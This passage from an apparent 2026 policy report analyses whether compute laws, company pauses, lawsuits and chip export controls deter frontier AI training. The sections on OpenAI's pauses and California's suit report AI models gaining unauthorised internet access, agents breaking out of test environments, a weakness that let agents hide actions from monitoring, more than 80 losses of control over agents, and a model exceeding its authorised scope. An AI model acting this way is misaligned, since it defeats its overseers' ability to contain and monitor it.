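If the US closed off both imports and rental, Chinese developers would depend on domestic chips and whatever they had stockpiled or could smuggle. Huawei is by far the largest domestic maker. Epoch AI expects it to produce about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, equivalent to 880,000 H100s, which is less than 4% of Nvidia's output of 23 million H100 equivalents. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, gives nearly the same share, 4% in 2026 and 2% in 2027, even on very generous assumptions about Huawei's factories.

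The main shortage is of high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory chips that keep an AI processor supplied with data. Half of Huawei's 2026 chips do without it because Huawei designed them for reading users' prompts, which needs less memory speed. Another 430,000 use foreign memory, mostly from a stockpile that will probably run out this year. Only about 240,000 would have Chinese high-bandwidth memory. If Huawei had to rely on Chinese memory alone, its output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

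This severely limits a Chinese research programme to rival OpenAI's, but it limits a single training run much less. The 240,000 chips are each about half as fast as an H100, so together they equal about 120,000 H100s, nearly four times what a 90-day run of 10²⁶ operations needs. Horinger has had the equivalent of 81,000 H100s since August and could in theory finish such a run in 36 days. It has only 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, the world's largest AI data centre, and would need about a year for a run of 10²⁷ operations.

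Real runs on Huawei chips would take longer, partly because Huawei's software is less mature than Nvidia's. Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 system, introduced in 2025, also links chips at less than half the speed of Nvidia's technology, according to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*. Reuters reported that DeepSeek used Huawei chips for some of the training of V4, which it released in April 2026. But Cunningham notes in *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* that Huawei's statement didn't specify which stage of training used them. Pre-training on Huawei chips would be good evidence that a Chinese developer could take over a large run without any American hardware, whereas fine-tuning on them would be a modest achievement.

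## What developers have done when rules and pauses applied

So far, the compute laws don't seem to have made any developer give up a training run, so they have probably left nothing for outside developers to take over. The larger interruptions of 2026 came from a government order that used no compute threshold, from accidents and from companies' own decisions. These interruptions are the closest thing to an experiment on whether other developers replace those that stop, although most were short and each stopped something different.

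### Compliance costs and maximum fines

No large developer appears to have published what it spends on complying with these laws. The earlier examples used a figure of $20 million a year, which would pay for 40 people at $500,000 each, a generous staff for writing a safety framework, filing reports and dealing with an auditor. That is 0.05% of yearly turnover for a company that turns over $40 billion. It is also 11% to 14% of the cost of a single run of 10²⁶ FLOP at the rental prices given above, but it would cover all of the company's models for the year. The company would be unlikely to cancel a run to save that amount.

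A start-up with $50 million in revenue has only the light duties. If two employees at the same salary can handle them, it pays $1 million, or 2% of its revenue, which is 40 times the large company's share. Sacks is right that the burden weighs more on small companies, but a start-up that can fund a training run of $140 million or more can probably afford another $1 million.

The maximum fines differ far more than the costs. The EU can fine the developer of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide yearly turnover, or €15 million if that is higher. For the company with $40 billion in turnover, the two laws compare as follows:

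| | California SB 53 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1.2 billion |
| Share of yearly turnover | 0.0025% | 3% |
| Time the company needs to take in that much | 13 minutes | 11 days |
| Compared with the cost of a 10²⁶ run | Less than 1% | 7 to 9 times as much |
| Chance of a fine that would outweigh a $20 million saving | None is high enough for one violation | 1.7% |

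The last row applies Becker's condition that the expected penalty must exceed the gain from the breach. California would have to be certain of proving more than 20 violations to make a $20 million saving unprofitable. The EU would need only a small chance of catching the company.

A company gains much more by avoiding a delay than by avoiding paperwork. Suppose that breaking a rule lets it release a model six weeks early, and that the model brings in a tenth of its sales. Those six weeks are worth about $460 million in revenue, so the EU's maximum fine would deter the breach only if the chance of paying it were above 38%. The company would gain less after costs, so a lower chance would be enough. A fine large enough to enforce a disclosure duty can therefore be too small to enforce a long delay. The European Commission can also order a developer to withdraw a model from the market, which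 is probably a stronger threat than the fine. If this company made a fifth of its sales in the EU, up to $8 billion a year would be at risk.

### Responses to the EU code and California's law

In July 2025 the Commission published a code of practice that developers can sign to show they comply with the AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French company Mistral signed it. Meta refused, saying the code created legal uncertainty and went further than the Act. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which is the one for models with systemic risk. It therefore accepted the duties that depend on compute and objected to those on transparency and copyright.

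These choices are weak evidence about deterrence, because signing commits a company only to a way of complying, and the Act binds Meta whether or not it signs. Still, the signatures are evidence against the idea that the leading American companies find the EU's threshold intolerable.

Meta also provides the clearest case of a developer withholding models from Europe. In July 2024 it said it would not release its upcoming multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, in the EU because the regulatory environment was too unpredictable. That same month it released Llama 3.1 405B in the EU, a text model trained with about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, nearly four times the EU's threshold. Meta still trained the image models, which were much smaller, but withheld them from the EU that autumn. A compute threshold can't explain that pattern, and the Act's duties for such models were still a year away.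 Meta's dispute with European privacy regulators over training on its users' posts is a more likely reason.

Developers can easily reduce their burden under the EU's rules by withholding a model, partly because the rules focus on what reaches the market. Huijts, a competition lawyer, argues that the AI Act generally doesn't cover internal research models or testing before release. A company that uses its best model only internally, or sells it only outside the EU, can avoid much of the burden without training any less.

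In the United States, developers have responded to state laws by publishing documents. Anthropic published a compliance framework for Senate Bill 53 in December 2025, shortly before the law took effect. OpenAI released its Frontier Governance Framework on the day the Illinois House passed its bill, and Mondaq reports that OpenAI designed it to fit all three state laws. Both companies had already published safety policies, so it is hard to say how much the laws changed beyond making some promises enforceable. A test or safeguard that a company adopted for the first time because a statute required it would be better evidence of the laws' effect.

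There is no documented case of a developer cancelling, shrinking or moving a training run because of a compute threshold. This is weaker evidence against deterrence than it may seem, because companies rarely announce planned runs and would have no reason to disclose that they had shrunk one to save on compliance. The lack of cases is consistent with the compliance cost calculations for leading developers, but it leaves open whether thresholds deter companies whose runs are near the limit.

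### Whether companies could leave California

A company can also escape a rule by moving, but Wiblin argues that the leading developers couldn't leave California quickly enough to matter. He thinks AI systems may be able to do nearly all the work of developing their successors by the summer of 2027, so a rule would have to take effect within about nine months. No company can move all its researchers out of the state in that time. Moving might not help anyway, because California's laws can, within limits, bind companies based elsewhere that do business in the state.

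However, companies may get more time than he allows. A law passed by the ordinary route in 2027 would take effect in January 2028, which gives them more than a year to prepare. They also wouldn't have to move everybody at once, because they could put new teams in other states. Much of their hardware is already elsewhere. Colossus 1, which Anthropic rents, is in Memphis. Musk moved the headquarters of Tesla and SpaceX from California to Texas, but both companies kept many of their engineers in California, which suggests that a legal address is much easier to move than a workforce.

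Whether relocating is worthwhile depends on what the law covers. Some lawyers believe the duties in Senate Bill 53 apply to any model offered in California, wherever the developer is based. If so, a company can avoid them only by giving up its Californian customers. For a company with annual revenue of $40 billion, 5% of it from California, that would cost $2 billion a year, a hundred times the assumed cost of compliance.

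Unlike a disclosure law, the proposed cap on automated research would restrict how a company develops its models. Avoiding that restriction could be worth far more than $2 billion, and a court might doubt that California can limit research carried out by people and computers in Tennessee. A company therefore has little reason to relocate over a disclosure law, but it might plausibly do so to avoid a strict cap if it has a year or two to arrange the move. Anthropic's first response was friendly, which was easy because the state's recommendations had no legal force. Its chief global affairs officer, Tino Cuéllar, told CalMatters that the company was encouraged by parts of the state's report, such as independent evaluation.

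### Six restraints in 2026

During 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each stopped an activity that earned them money or improved their models. Restricting sales affects users immediately and training only later, through revenue, while restricting training affects model development first and may go unnoticed by customers for months.

| Restraint | What stopped | What continued |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos, February to June | General release | Sales of other Claude models |
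| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, 12 June to 1 July | All customer access | Sales of older Claude models |
| OpenAI, two weeks in August | Reinforcement learning for models meant for release | Sales |
| OpenAI, 20 September to 1 October | Reinforcement learning and internal use of its most capable models | Sales |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, from late September | Public release planned for October | Sales of GPT-6 Astra |
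| Anthropic's next model, November to at least January | Pre-training | Sales and smaller research projects |

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

The June suspension is the only one of the six that a government ordered. Fortune (2026) reported that the US Commerce Department used export controls to bar Anthropic from supplying its two newest models to any foreign national, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own non-citizen employees. Anthropic said that it had to switch the models off for everyone. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig, the government was worried about a way to bypass the safeguards that limit Fable 5's use for hacking, which Anthropic described as a narrow problem. Customers regained access on 1 July, after about three weeks, according to *Fable’s Return and Fallout*.

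Users had an alternative almost immediately. Z.ai released its open model GLM-5.2 on 16 June, at about a tenth of Fable 5's price, and the programming tools Cline and Kilo Code offered it the same day. But customers could also stay with Anthropic and use Claude Opus 4.8, and many probably did. Bratton reported that summer in *Anthropic’s Claude Code Reigns Despite Rising Interest in Codex, Open-Source Models* that Claude Code remained dominant among programming tools, even though customers' bills had risen sharply.

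Loyalty alone is unlikely to explain this. Bratton adds that companies had moved to Claude Code in large numbers between late 2025 and early 2026, often replacing GitHub Copilot or Cursor. Business customers can evidently switch within a few months when they have a reason to. Losing the best model for three weeks, while the second best was still available, gave them little reason to switch. A six-month suspension might have turned out very differently.

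The episode provides almost no evidence about training. Z.ai must have trained GLM-5.2 before the suspension began, so the order can't have caused that run. The suspension could have helped rivals fund training by shifting sales to them. A company with $40 billion in annual revenue takes in about $2.1 billion over 19 days. If a tenth of that went to rivals, they would gain roughly $210 million, enough to pay for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP. Nobody has shown that anything like this happened. The order may also have slowed Anthropic's own research, because its non-citizen employees lost the right to use the new models.

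### OpenAI's pauses and the models it withheld

On 18 August, OpenAI announced a pause following the break-in at Hugging Face. The next day, *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* (Siegler, 2026) compared the industry to a motor race under a yellow flag, when drivers slow down together and nobody may overtake. If the comparison was right, rivals slowed down too instead of replacing OpenAI. However, this was one columnist's impression of a few weeks. Siegler also mentioned a White House plan to vet new models before their wide release, so other companies may have been waiting for the government.

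The September pause began after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI then had teams of AI agents try to break out of its restricted research environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws in open-source software and mistakes in OpenAI's own configuration. OpenAI fixed these, tightened its networks and resumed training 11 days after stopping, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

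This pause probably made later training safer, but it did not fix everything. On 22 October, the evaluators METR and Redwood Research reported further weaknesses from a review earlier in the year, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified this, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports.

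Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, two days into the pause. It must have finished training the model earlier, so the release doesn't show that a rival took advantage of the pause. To find out whether a rival sped up, one would need to know when it started its training runs and how much computing power it gave them, before and during the pause, but the companies don't publish this. Eleven days may in any case be too short for a rival to change its plans, let alone obtain more chips.

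Reuters reported that OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in the same month because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI still has the model, so its researchers may still be able to use it even though customers can't. If DeepSeek and Moonshot relied on GPT-6 Astra as heavily as The Information's anonymous sources claimed, they can't do the same with a successor that nobody outside OpenAI can use. Withholding a finished model might then slow followers more than an 11-day pause in training would.

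Customers had other new models to choose from. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), and Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. Both companies had almost certainly started work on their models before OpenAI shelved its own, and there is no sign that OpenAI's decision caused any of these releases.

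Anthropic's decision to hold Mythos back is a better test of what a developer loses through restraint, because it lasted about four months. In an October post quoted in Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, Amodei wrote that the company had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". In April, while Mythos was still unavailable to the public, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made a jump in hacking ability that AISI mentions alongside Mythos Preview's. A rival had therefore supplied something comparable before the restraint ended. OpenAI didn't need to speed up to do this, since it would surely have built GPT-5.5 anyway. When two companies are only months apart, the second makes up for the first's restraint by keeping to its own schedule.

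### Anthropic's postponed training run

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed the pre-training of its next model from November to January. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that no safety incident prompted the delay. The company wanted to better protect the model's parameters and improve its alignment, meaning how well it pursues the goals its developers intend. It had moved dozens of technical employees to safety work, was moving more than 100 others, and had found and fixed over 18,000 security problems in its systems. It would delay pre-training further if its progress was unsatisfactory in January. It would also wait 14 days before using any new frontier model for research into more capable ones.

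Anthropic is continuing its smaller research projects during the training delay, and Amodei acknowledges that these will make up part of the lost time, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). If the researchers find better algorithms in those weeks, the run that starts in January may produce a stronger model than the November run would have.

Tech Trenches, a blog very critical of Anthropic, points out that nobody outside the company can check either date. On 26 October, Anthropic had already listed a delay of "more than a month" among the risks to investors in the prospectus for its share sale. The blog complains that the company later presented the same delay as leadership on safety, but concedes that something probably was delayed, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. Anthropic's shares rose by about 7% on the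 morning the essay came out. That may show that investors expected the delay to cost the company little, but index funds also had to buy the shares that day, so the rise is poor evidence either way.

How much the delay achieves depends on how far behind the nearest rival is. Amodei describes six weeks as very substantial because American leaders are rarely more than a few months apart and Chinese models are generally 6 to 12 months behind them. Suppose Anthropic would otherwise have reached some capability first and its rivals don't depend on it at all. If the nearest rival is three months behind, the capability arrives six weeks later. If the rival is one month behind, the capability arrives one month later. If the rival is level, the capability isn't delayed at all, and this may well be the case, since Google and OpenAI both have models near the frontier. Chinese developers are too far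 behind to matter over six weeks, so only American companies, which the state laws already cover, could make the delay useless.

So far none of Anthropic's rivals has announced a matching delay. OpenAI published a statement on the same day, in which Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for limits on how far a superintelligence may exceed human capabilities. Tech Trenches notes that the statement contains no numerical threshold, timetable or means of enforcement. Google's Logan Kilpatrick had said in September that his company was seeing early signs of recursive self-improvement, and Google continued its Gemini 4 releases through the first weeks of Anthropic's delay. By early December, rivals had had only a few days to respond to the essay and little more than a month to respond to the prospectus, so it is too soon to say whether they will follow the delay, speed up or ignore it.

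Anthropic's rivals also have a legal reason to be careful about copying its delay. A lawsuit filed in September accuses Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI of illegally agreeing to slow AI development, possibly harming paying subscribers (Scripps News, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026). Huijts sees a similar risk under EU competition law, though he thinks companies can discuss common safety standards if they don't keep newcomers out. Copying Anthropic's delay might give the plaintiffs another argument, so a rival that doesn't delay doesn't necessarily want to race.

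### Anthropic's belief that others would build it

Anthropic's founders started from something close to the replacement view. In a statement quoted by Lawfare, a website on law and national security, the company calls its existence a bet that "if powerful AI is coming regardless", safety-focused developers should be at the frontier. Amodei (2026) repeated the idea in his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writing that not building AI either deprives people of its benefits or "simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers".

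Because of this belief, Anthropic revised its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out its safety commitments, in February 2026. It had pledged to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Under the new version, if Anthropic lacks a significant lead over its competitors, it no longer promises to pause. California's law, then less than two months old, didn't prevent the change because it lets companies decide what to commit to.

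The new condition makes some sense under the delay formula, because with no lead and no follower dependence, a pause by one company delays nothing and leaves a possibly less careful rival in front. But if every company adopts the condition and several are roughly level, none has a significant lead, so none has promised to pause, even if each would gladly pause together with the others, much as in Fudenberg and Koh's model. Anthropic also decides for itself what counts as a significant lead.

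The company's actions in November went further than this policy required, at least if its lead is as short as Amodei suggests. They still fit a belief that rivals would replace a developer that held back, because six weeks is short enough for a leader to survive. In the same essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls stopping AI development altogether "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build it first. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, disagrees and would pause research as soon as possible to gain time for a deal with China. If the talks failed, he would resume as slowly as the US could manage without losing to China, so the length of the lead limits his plan too.

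But Amodei also believes that a leading company pulls the others towards good practice, in what he calls a race to the top. When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of a safety measure, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then nearly always take more interest in the measure. He admits that being ahead "also accelerates the field". Mowshowitz considers this a serious objection, since Anthropic's example draws rivals into a race towards superintelligence as well as one towards safety.

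If leading makes rivals go faster, holding back should slow them at least somewhat. So on Amodei's own account, follower dependence among the American leaders is above zero and replacement is less than complete, though he doesn't say by how much. His opinion deserves some weight because he sees more of the competition than outsiders do. But a company that sells powerful models has an obvious interest in believing that someone else would have built them.

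### California's suit against OpenAI

General laws can also deter developers without a compute threshold. On 16 November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that he accuses the company of creating a public nuisance by testing dangerous models without adequate security or monitoring, and of violating the state's Unfair Competition Law. OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out for a problem every major AI laboratory has identified.

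Bonta is asking for $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026), OpenAI told his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. If a court counted 80 violations by each of the two named OpenAI companies, the penalty would be $400,000, less than the maximum for one violation of Senate Bill 53. But the complaint also alleges misleading statements about safety. If the court counted a violation by each company for every customer who was misled, the penalty for 240,000 customers would be $1.2 billion, which is also the EU's maximum for a company with $40 billion in turnover.

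The other remedies may worry OpenAI more. Bonta wants the court to order the company to change how it works and give up profits from the alleged conduct, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) reports that the orders would include monitoring systems and secure testing environments. Such an order would regulate development itself, which the state's disclosure law barely does.

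A suit like this also avoids the problems of a fixed threshold, because it could apply to a start-up whose efficient model took 10²⁴ FLOP as easily as to OpenAI. A developer can't avoid a suit just by shrinking a run or staying small. Suits are less useful against a foreign developer with no property or business in California. They also come after the harm, and companies have to guess beforehand what a judge will consider adequate. The deterrent is stronger for companies with a lot to lose, since a start-up with few assets can't pay a large judgment.

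The suit can't have caused OpenAI's pauses, which came before the complaint and the investigative subpoena that Bonta's office served in October. The company may have expected legal trouble from July onwards, but it also had good reason to fix systems that its own agents were breaking out of. Much of what the state knows about the 80 incidents came from OpenAI, so the suit could convince other developers that it is safer to tell the authorities as little as the law allows. No court has yet ruled on any of the claims.

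## Extending a rule to developers outside it

A government worried that other developers will replace those it restrains can try to extend its rule to them, or at least slow them down. Fist, Khan and colleagues offer a standard for judging such attempts in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, written for the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank. They aren't certain that slowing AI development is worth the downsides, and for now would accept only policies that meet five criteria. A policy should target only activities that could cause serious and irreversible harm, slow the spread of existing AI as little as possible, and do little harm if the danger turns out to be small. It should not create an agency that somebody is likely to misuse, for instance to concentrate power in a few companies. It should also avoid "systematically disadvantaging more cautious labs and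 countries".

Most arrangements in which one developer stops and its rivals continue do poorly on the last criterion. Governments can try to meet it by controlling access to customers or the supply of chips, or by making agreements with one another.

### Access to customers

A law can apply to any model offered to local users, wherever the developer is based. On the broadest reading, the three state laws already apply this way. A foreign developer then faces a choice much like that of a company near a compute threshold. It complies if its profit from those users exceeds the cost of doing so, and otherwise it stops selling there.

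That choice depends heavily on the kind of rule. Suppose a Chinese company earns $30 million a year from American customers and $500 million from everyone else. If American law requires documents and tests that cost $10 million, the company will probably comply. If American law forbids serving a model trained with more than a certain amount of compute, the company would probably give up the $30 million rather than train a weaker model for everyone. Market access can therefore extend a disclosure or testing duty to foreign developers, but it is a weak way to extend a compute cap.

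When a foreign developer leaves a regulated market, its customers there turn to companies that comply. This is the reverse of the replacement Sacks fears, but it happens only within that market. The developer can still sell its model elsewhere or use it internally for research.

Restrictions based on location are also hard to enforce. Chhabra (2025), testifying to a Senate committee for Anthropic, said the company refuses service to China and to majority-Chinese-owned firms anywhere. Yet Chinese resellers offer access to Claude through proxies abroad, according to ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* American customers could presumably use similar services to reach a forbidden foreign model.

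Open-weight models are even harder to regulate. The state laws' definition of "deploy" includes making a model available for copying, so a foreign company that publishes parameters might count as deploying its model in New York. But no court can recall the copies, and a cloud company that runs one isn't a frontier developer, because it didn't train the model. Legislators could instead require cloud companies to host only models whose developers comply. This would affect most business customers, who want a reliable supplier, but not people who run anonymous copies on their own machines. It would also take cheap models away from legitimate users, including defenders such as Hugging Face.

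### What chip export controls have done

American export controls affect foreign developers whether or not they want American customers. The most useful 2026 estimate of how far a chip shortage sets back Chinese developers comes from IFP, as summarised by ChinaTalk. The top American laboratories have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones, even counting what the Chinese companies rent abroad. Based on how capabilities have grown with compute, IFP calculates that this alone should put the Americans about 13 months ahead. Epoch AI's data show an average gap of only about seven months. IFP estimates that distillation recovers about 6.5 months for the Chinese developers, which would account for the difference.

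The 13 months agree well with growth rates given earlier. If the largest runs grow fourfold a year and better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given capability threefold, effective compute grows twelvefold a year. An advantage of 16 times is then worth:

12 × ln 16 / ln 12 ≈ 13.4 months

Export controls probably explain only part of that advantage. American companies earn and spend far more on AI, so they would own more chips even without the controls. It is also hard to say how many more Nvidia chips Chinese companies would have bought. The estimate comes from a general trend, not from records of training runs that Chinese companies postponed.

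In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian argues that a shortage of advanced chips and memory limits Chinese computing power. China generates about twice as much electricity as the US, but electricity can't make up for missing chips. She adds that Chinese laboratories struggle to recruit researchers who work in the US, partly because researchers have less freedom to try new ideas when compute is scarce.

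However, the controls have large gaps. Smuggled and rented chips made up just over half of the 2.8 million H100-equivalents in ChinaTalk's earlier count of China's computing power. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company and major Nvidia customer, faces allegations that it helped supply restricted chips to China.

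Chinese developers also get more out of the chips they have, though scarcity probably does not make them more inventive than their rivals. ChinaTalk cites an argument by Epoch AI's Anson Ho that there is no reason for laboratories with little compute to find better algorithms faster than laboratories with plenty, which can run more experiments. Chinese innovations also spread to American companies. The shortage therefore seems to be a handicap, and Chinese developers have probably reduced it more by smuggling, renting and copying than by greater efficiency.

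The US is now trying to close the first two of those routes. Since 19 November 2026, a Commerce Department rule has required licences for certain chip shipments to overseas data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies (Kasanmascheff, 2026, *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*). Operators may also need a licence before they start using chips they already have to serve such customers. The House has also passed a bill that would let the department require licences for remote access itself.

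By 4 December congressional leaders had agreed to attach three more bills to the annual defence bill, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, but Congress had not yet passed the package. As introduced, the AI Overwatch Act would give Congress 30 days to block certain licences for chip exports to China. The Match Act covers chipmaking equipment, and the Chip Security Act covers tracking chips after they leave the US. Nvidia had already stopped selling the H200, the most advanced chip it could legally sell in China.

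If these measures removed every smuggled and rented chip, China's computing power would roughly halve. At twelvefold annual growth, making up a halving takes a little over three months, so the American lead might grow by about that much. This estimate is optimistic, since smuggled chips already in China will keep working for years.

Chip factories are fully booked, so when a Chinese company can't buy a chip, Nvidia sells it to someone else, probably an American company. A Malaysian data centre that loses a Chinese tenant will look for a new one. Export controls therefore lengthen the American lead, but they don't by themselves reduce the total amount of training worldwide.

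### Amodei's plan to protect the lead

Amodei's essay of 30 November 2026 proposes to use such a lead to slow down. Its domestic half has five parts:

- Companies would assess the risks each time they start to train a new frontier model or use one internally, and would publicly disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the models.
- Independent evaluators would work inside the companies with roughly the access of an employee.
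- A much more capable new model could not help to improve its successors for 60 to 90 days, and an agency could lengthen the wait substantially.
- Regulators could block a model that crossed a capability threshold without a matching improvement in safety and security.

Amodei would also control exports of chips and chipmaking equipment, block China's remote access to data centres, better protect model parameters and algorithmic secrets, and crack down on distillation. He calls the combination "the best of both worlds" (The National, *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update*, 2026). He asked Congress to pass the three chip bills.

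The reasoning comes from his September essay, which Qian quotes. He argues that pacing by democracies "will be limited by the lead that US companies have over authoritarian regimes", because a longer slowdown would let unrestrained Chinese projects pull ahead. A longer lead therefore leaves more room for caution. The plan also meets IFP's criterion about cautious countries better than a domestic slowdown alone, because it also slows the less cautious side.

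The waiting period would probably delay the leaders by less than their present seven-month lead, so they should stay ahead even if Chinese developers don't slow down at all. Lifland estimates that with a wait of 60 to 90 days, AI would take over all AI research about 2 months later, and nearly all white-collar work 3.5 to 5 months later. These are medians of very uncertain projections, which assume that the wait begins in January 2027 and applies to every improvement in a model.

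The figures from ChinaTalk also allow a rough estimate of how much longer the leaders could wait. Suppose Chinese developers normally reach a capability 7 months after the leaders but would need 13.5 months without American models and methods to follow, and that following only helps them match what the leaders have already done. If a rule delays the leaders, the Chinese developers then reach the capability either 7 months after the leaders do or 13.5 months after the leaders would have without the rule, whichever comes first.

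| Delay of the leaders | Leaders arrive | Chinese developers arrive | Follower dependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | Month 6 | Month 13 | 1 |
| 12 months | Month 12 | Month 13.5 | 0.54 |
| 24 months | Month 24 | Month 13.5 | 0.27 |

Dependence falls as the delay grows. The leaders would still arrive first after a one-year delay, but not after a two-year delay. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September, would pause advanced development in the US until Congress passes comprehensive rules. If that took two years, the last row would apply.

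The table may be too favourable to the leaders. If the skills Chinese developers have already copied also speed up their own research, they would catch up before month 13.5, possibly as early as month 7, and a crackdown on distillation would give the leaders more time. Without that speed-up, as in the table, a crackdown would keep new capabilities from Chinese developers for longer, but the leaders would still lose first place if they waited more than 13.5 months. Only slower Chinese research would extend that limit, which is an argument for prioritising chip controls over measures against copying.

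ChinaTalk makes a similar case for two kinds of domestic rule. The first limits what companies put into research, such as compute. Each step in capability takes several times more compute than the last, so giving up a large share of compute delays a company less than one might expect. At the growth rates above, halving the leaders' research compute would set them back a little over three months. Reducing it from half of all their compute to 5%, roughly what Lifland and colleagues propose, would set them back about 11 months, most of the 13-month advantage. The true delay would grow over time, since companies with less compute also find fewer new algorithms.

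The second kind of rule makes companies wait longer before releasing finished models. Chinese developers then have fewer new models to learn from, so the gap may stay the same or widen. Freedom Bunker reports that Anthropic has already paused general releases of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse. But delaying releases doesn't slow development at the leading companies, which can still use an unreleased model for internal research that speeds up work on its successor.

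Some critics think the whole plan is too weak. In Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026), Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI says that nothing in the plan would stop progress from accelerating dramatically. Charlie Bullock of LawAI likes many of the proposals but doubts that Anthropic will fight for them. He says the only federal bill its lobbyists had promoted was an October draft that would have overridden some state laws and limited the government's power to block models. This appears to be the draft that Sacks attacked for covering too many companies. Bullock's complaint is about Anthropic's conduct, so the proposals could be sound even if he is right.

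Lifland's more basic objection is that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, while the American lead is a matter of months. On that view, no plausible export control would extend the lead enough, and an international agreement is probably necessary. Mowshowitz is less worried than Amodei about losing the lead. In his response to the essay, he asks Amodei whether he would support an indefinite pause that included everyone.

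Qian asks how large a lead would be enough. People in Washington told her that the US should get further ahead so that it would feel comfortable slowing down, but none had a clear figure. If the answer is always "larger", a government can tighten export controls every year without ever restraining its own companies. Congress could reduce that danger by stating in advance how large a lead would trigger which domestic limits.

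### Whether controls create a second supplier

Critics of export controls argue that they push China to build its own chip supply. A Chinese developer that can't buy from Nvidia buys from Huawei, and the money helps Huawei develop better chips. In time the US could lose the sales and its control over who can train large models.

Chhabra replies that China wants self-sufficiency anyway. He says its "dual circulation" policy aims to make China independent of foreign inputs while making the rest of the world depend on Chinese products. If he is right, continued chip sales would do little to slow Huawei and would give Chinese developers more compute now. Anthropic is not neutral here, because it benefits from weaker Chinese rivals. Even if China wanted its own chip industry before the controls, they could have made that goal more urgent.

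For the next few years, the benefits of the controls seem to outweigh the losses. Huawei's output is under 4% of Nvidia's, and its shortage of memory will be hard to fix quickly. The longer-term result depends on equipment as well as chips. In 2026 ASML, the Dutch maker of chipmaking machines, expected about 20% of that year's revenue to come from China, according to Eastland, so foreign suppliers were still equipping Chinese factories. Blocking chip sales to China while selling it the machines gives Huawei both customers and tools. The Match Act is meant to end that combination, though it would give Chinese toolmakers a protected market.

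The objection is stronger against a long slowdown, because a Chinese supply that matures in the 2030s could arrive halfway through the many years that Lifland thinks the US needs. That supply would come too late to matter if the US needs only an extra six months at some point before 2029.

### Chips as a reason to join

Access to chips can also give countries a reason to regulate frontier AI. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes an agreement under which a country could import advanced chips only if an international agency had certified its rules on frontier AI. He bases the proposal on the nuclear non-proliferation regime and thinks chips may suit this approach better than nuclear materials do, because fewer companies make them. Each of the controlled nuclear goods has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in the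 chip supply chain have only one to three companies.

This would satisfy IFP's criterion directly, because a cautious country would gain chips instead of losing business. It would also work on countries such as the Gulf states, which could otherwise host the training runs that the US and China gave up. But Belfield expects such institutions to take years or even decades to build, and each improvement in Huawei's chips reduces what China would gain by joining. The US also can't offer this inducement if it keeps its ban in place whatever China does. In his November essay, Amodei says he wants to coordinate with China on safety while "holding the line on export controls", so he would have to offer something else. A slower American pace might be enough if Beijing fears an accident as much as he does.

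### Caps from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP

Several groups have drafted international agreements that would forbid training above a compute cap. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals, including four from 2025 that are the only ones to give figures. The last column uses the speed assumed earlier, 4 × 10¹⁴ useful FLOP per second per H100.

| Proposal | Forbidden above | Licence or monitoring above | H100s to reach the cap in 90 days |
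|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²² FLOP | 320 |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ FLOP | No figure | 3,200 |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 320,000 |
| Aguirre | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 320,000 |

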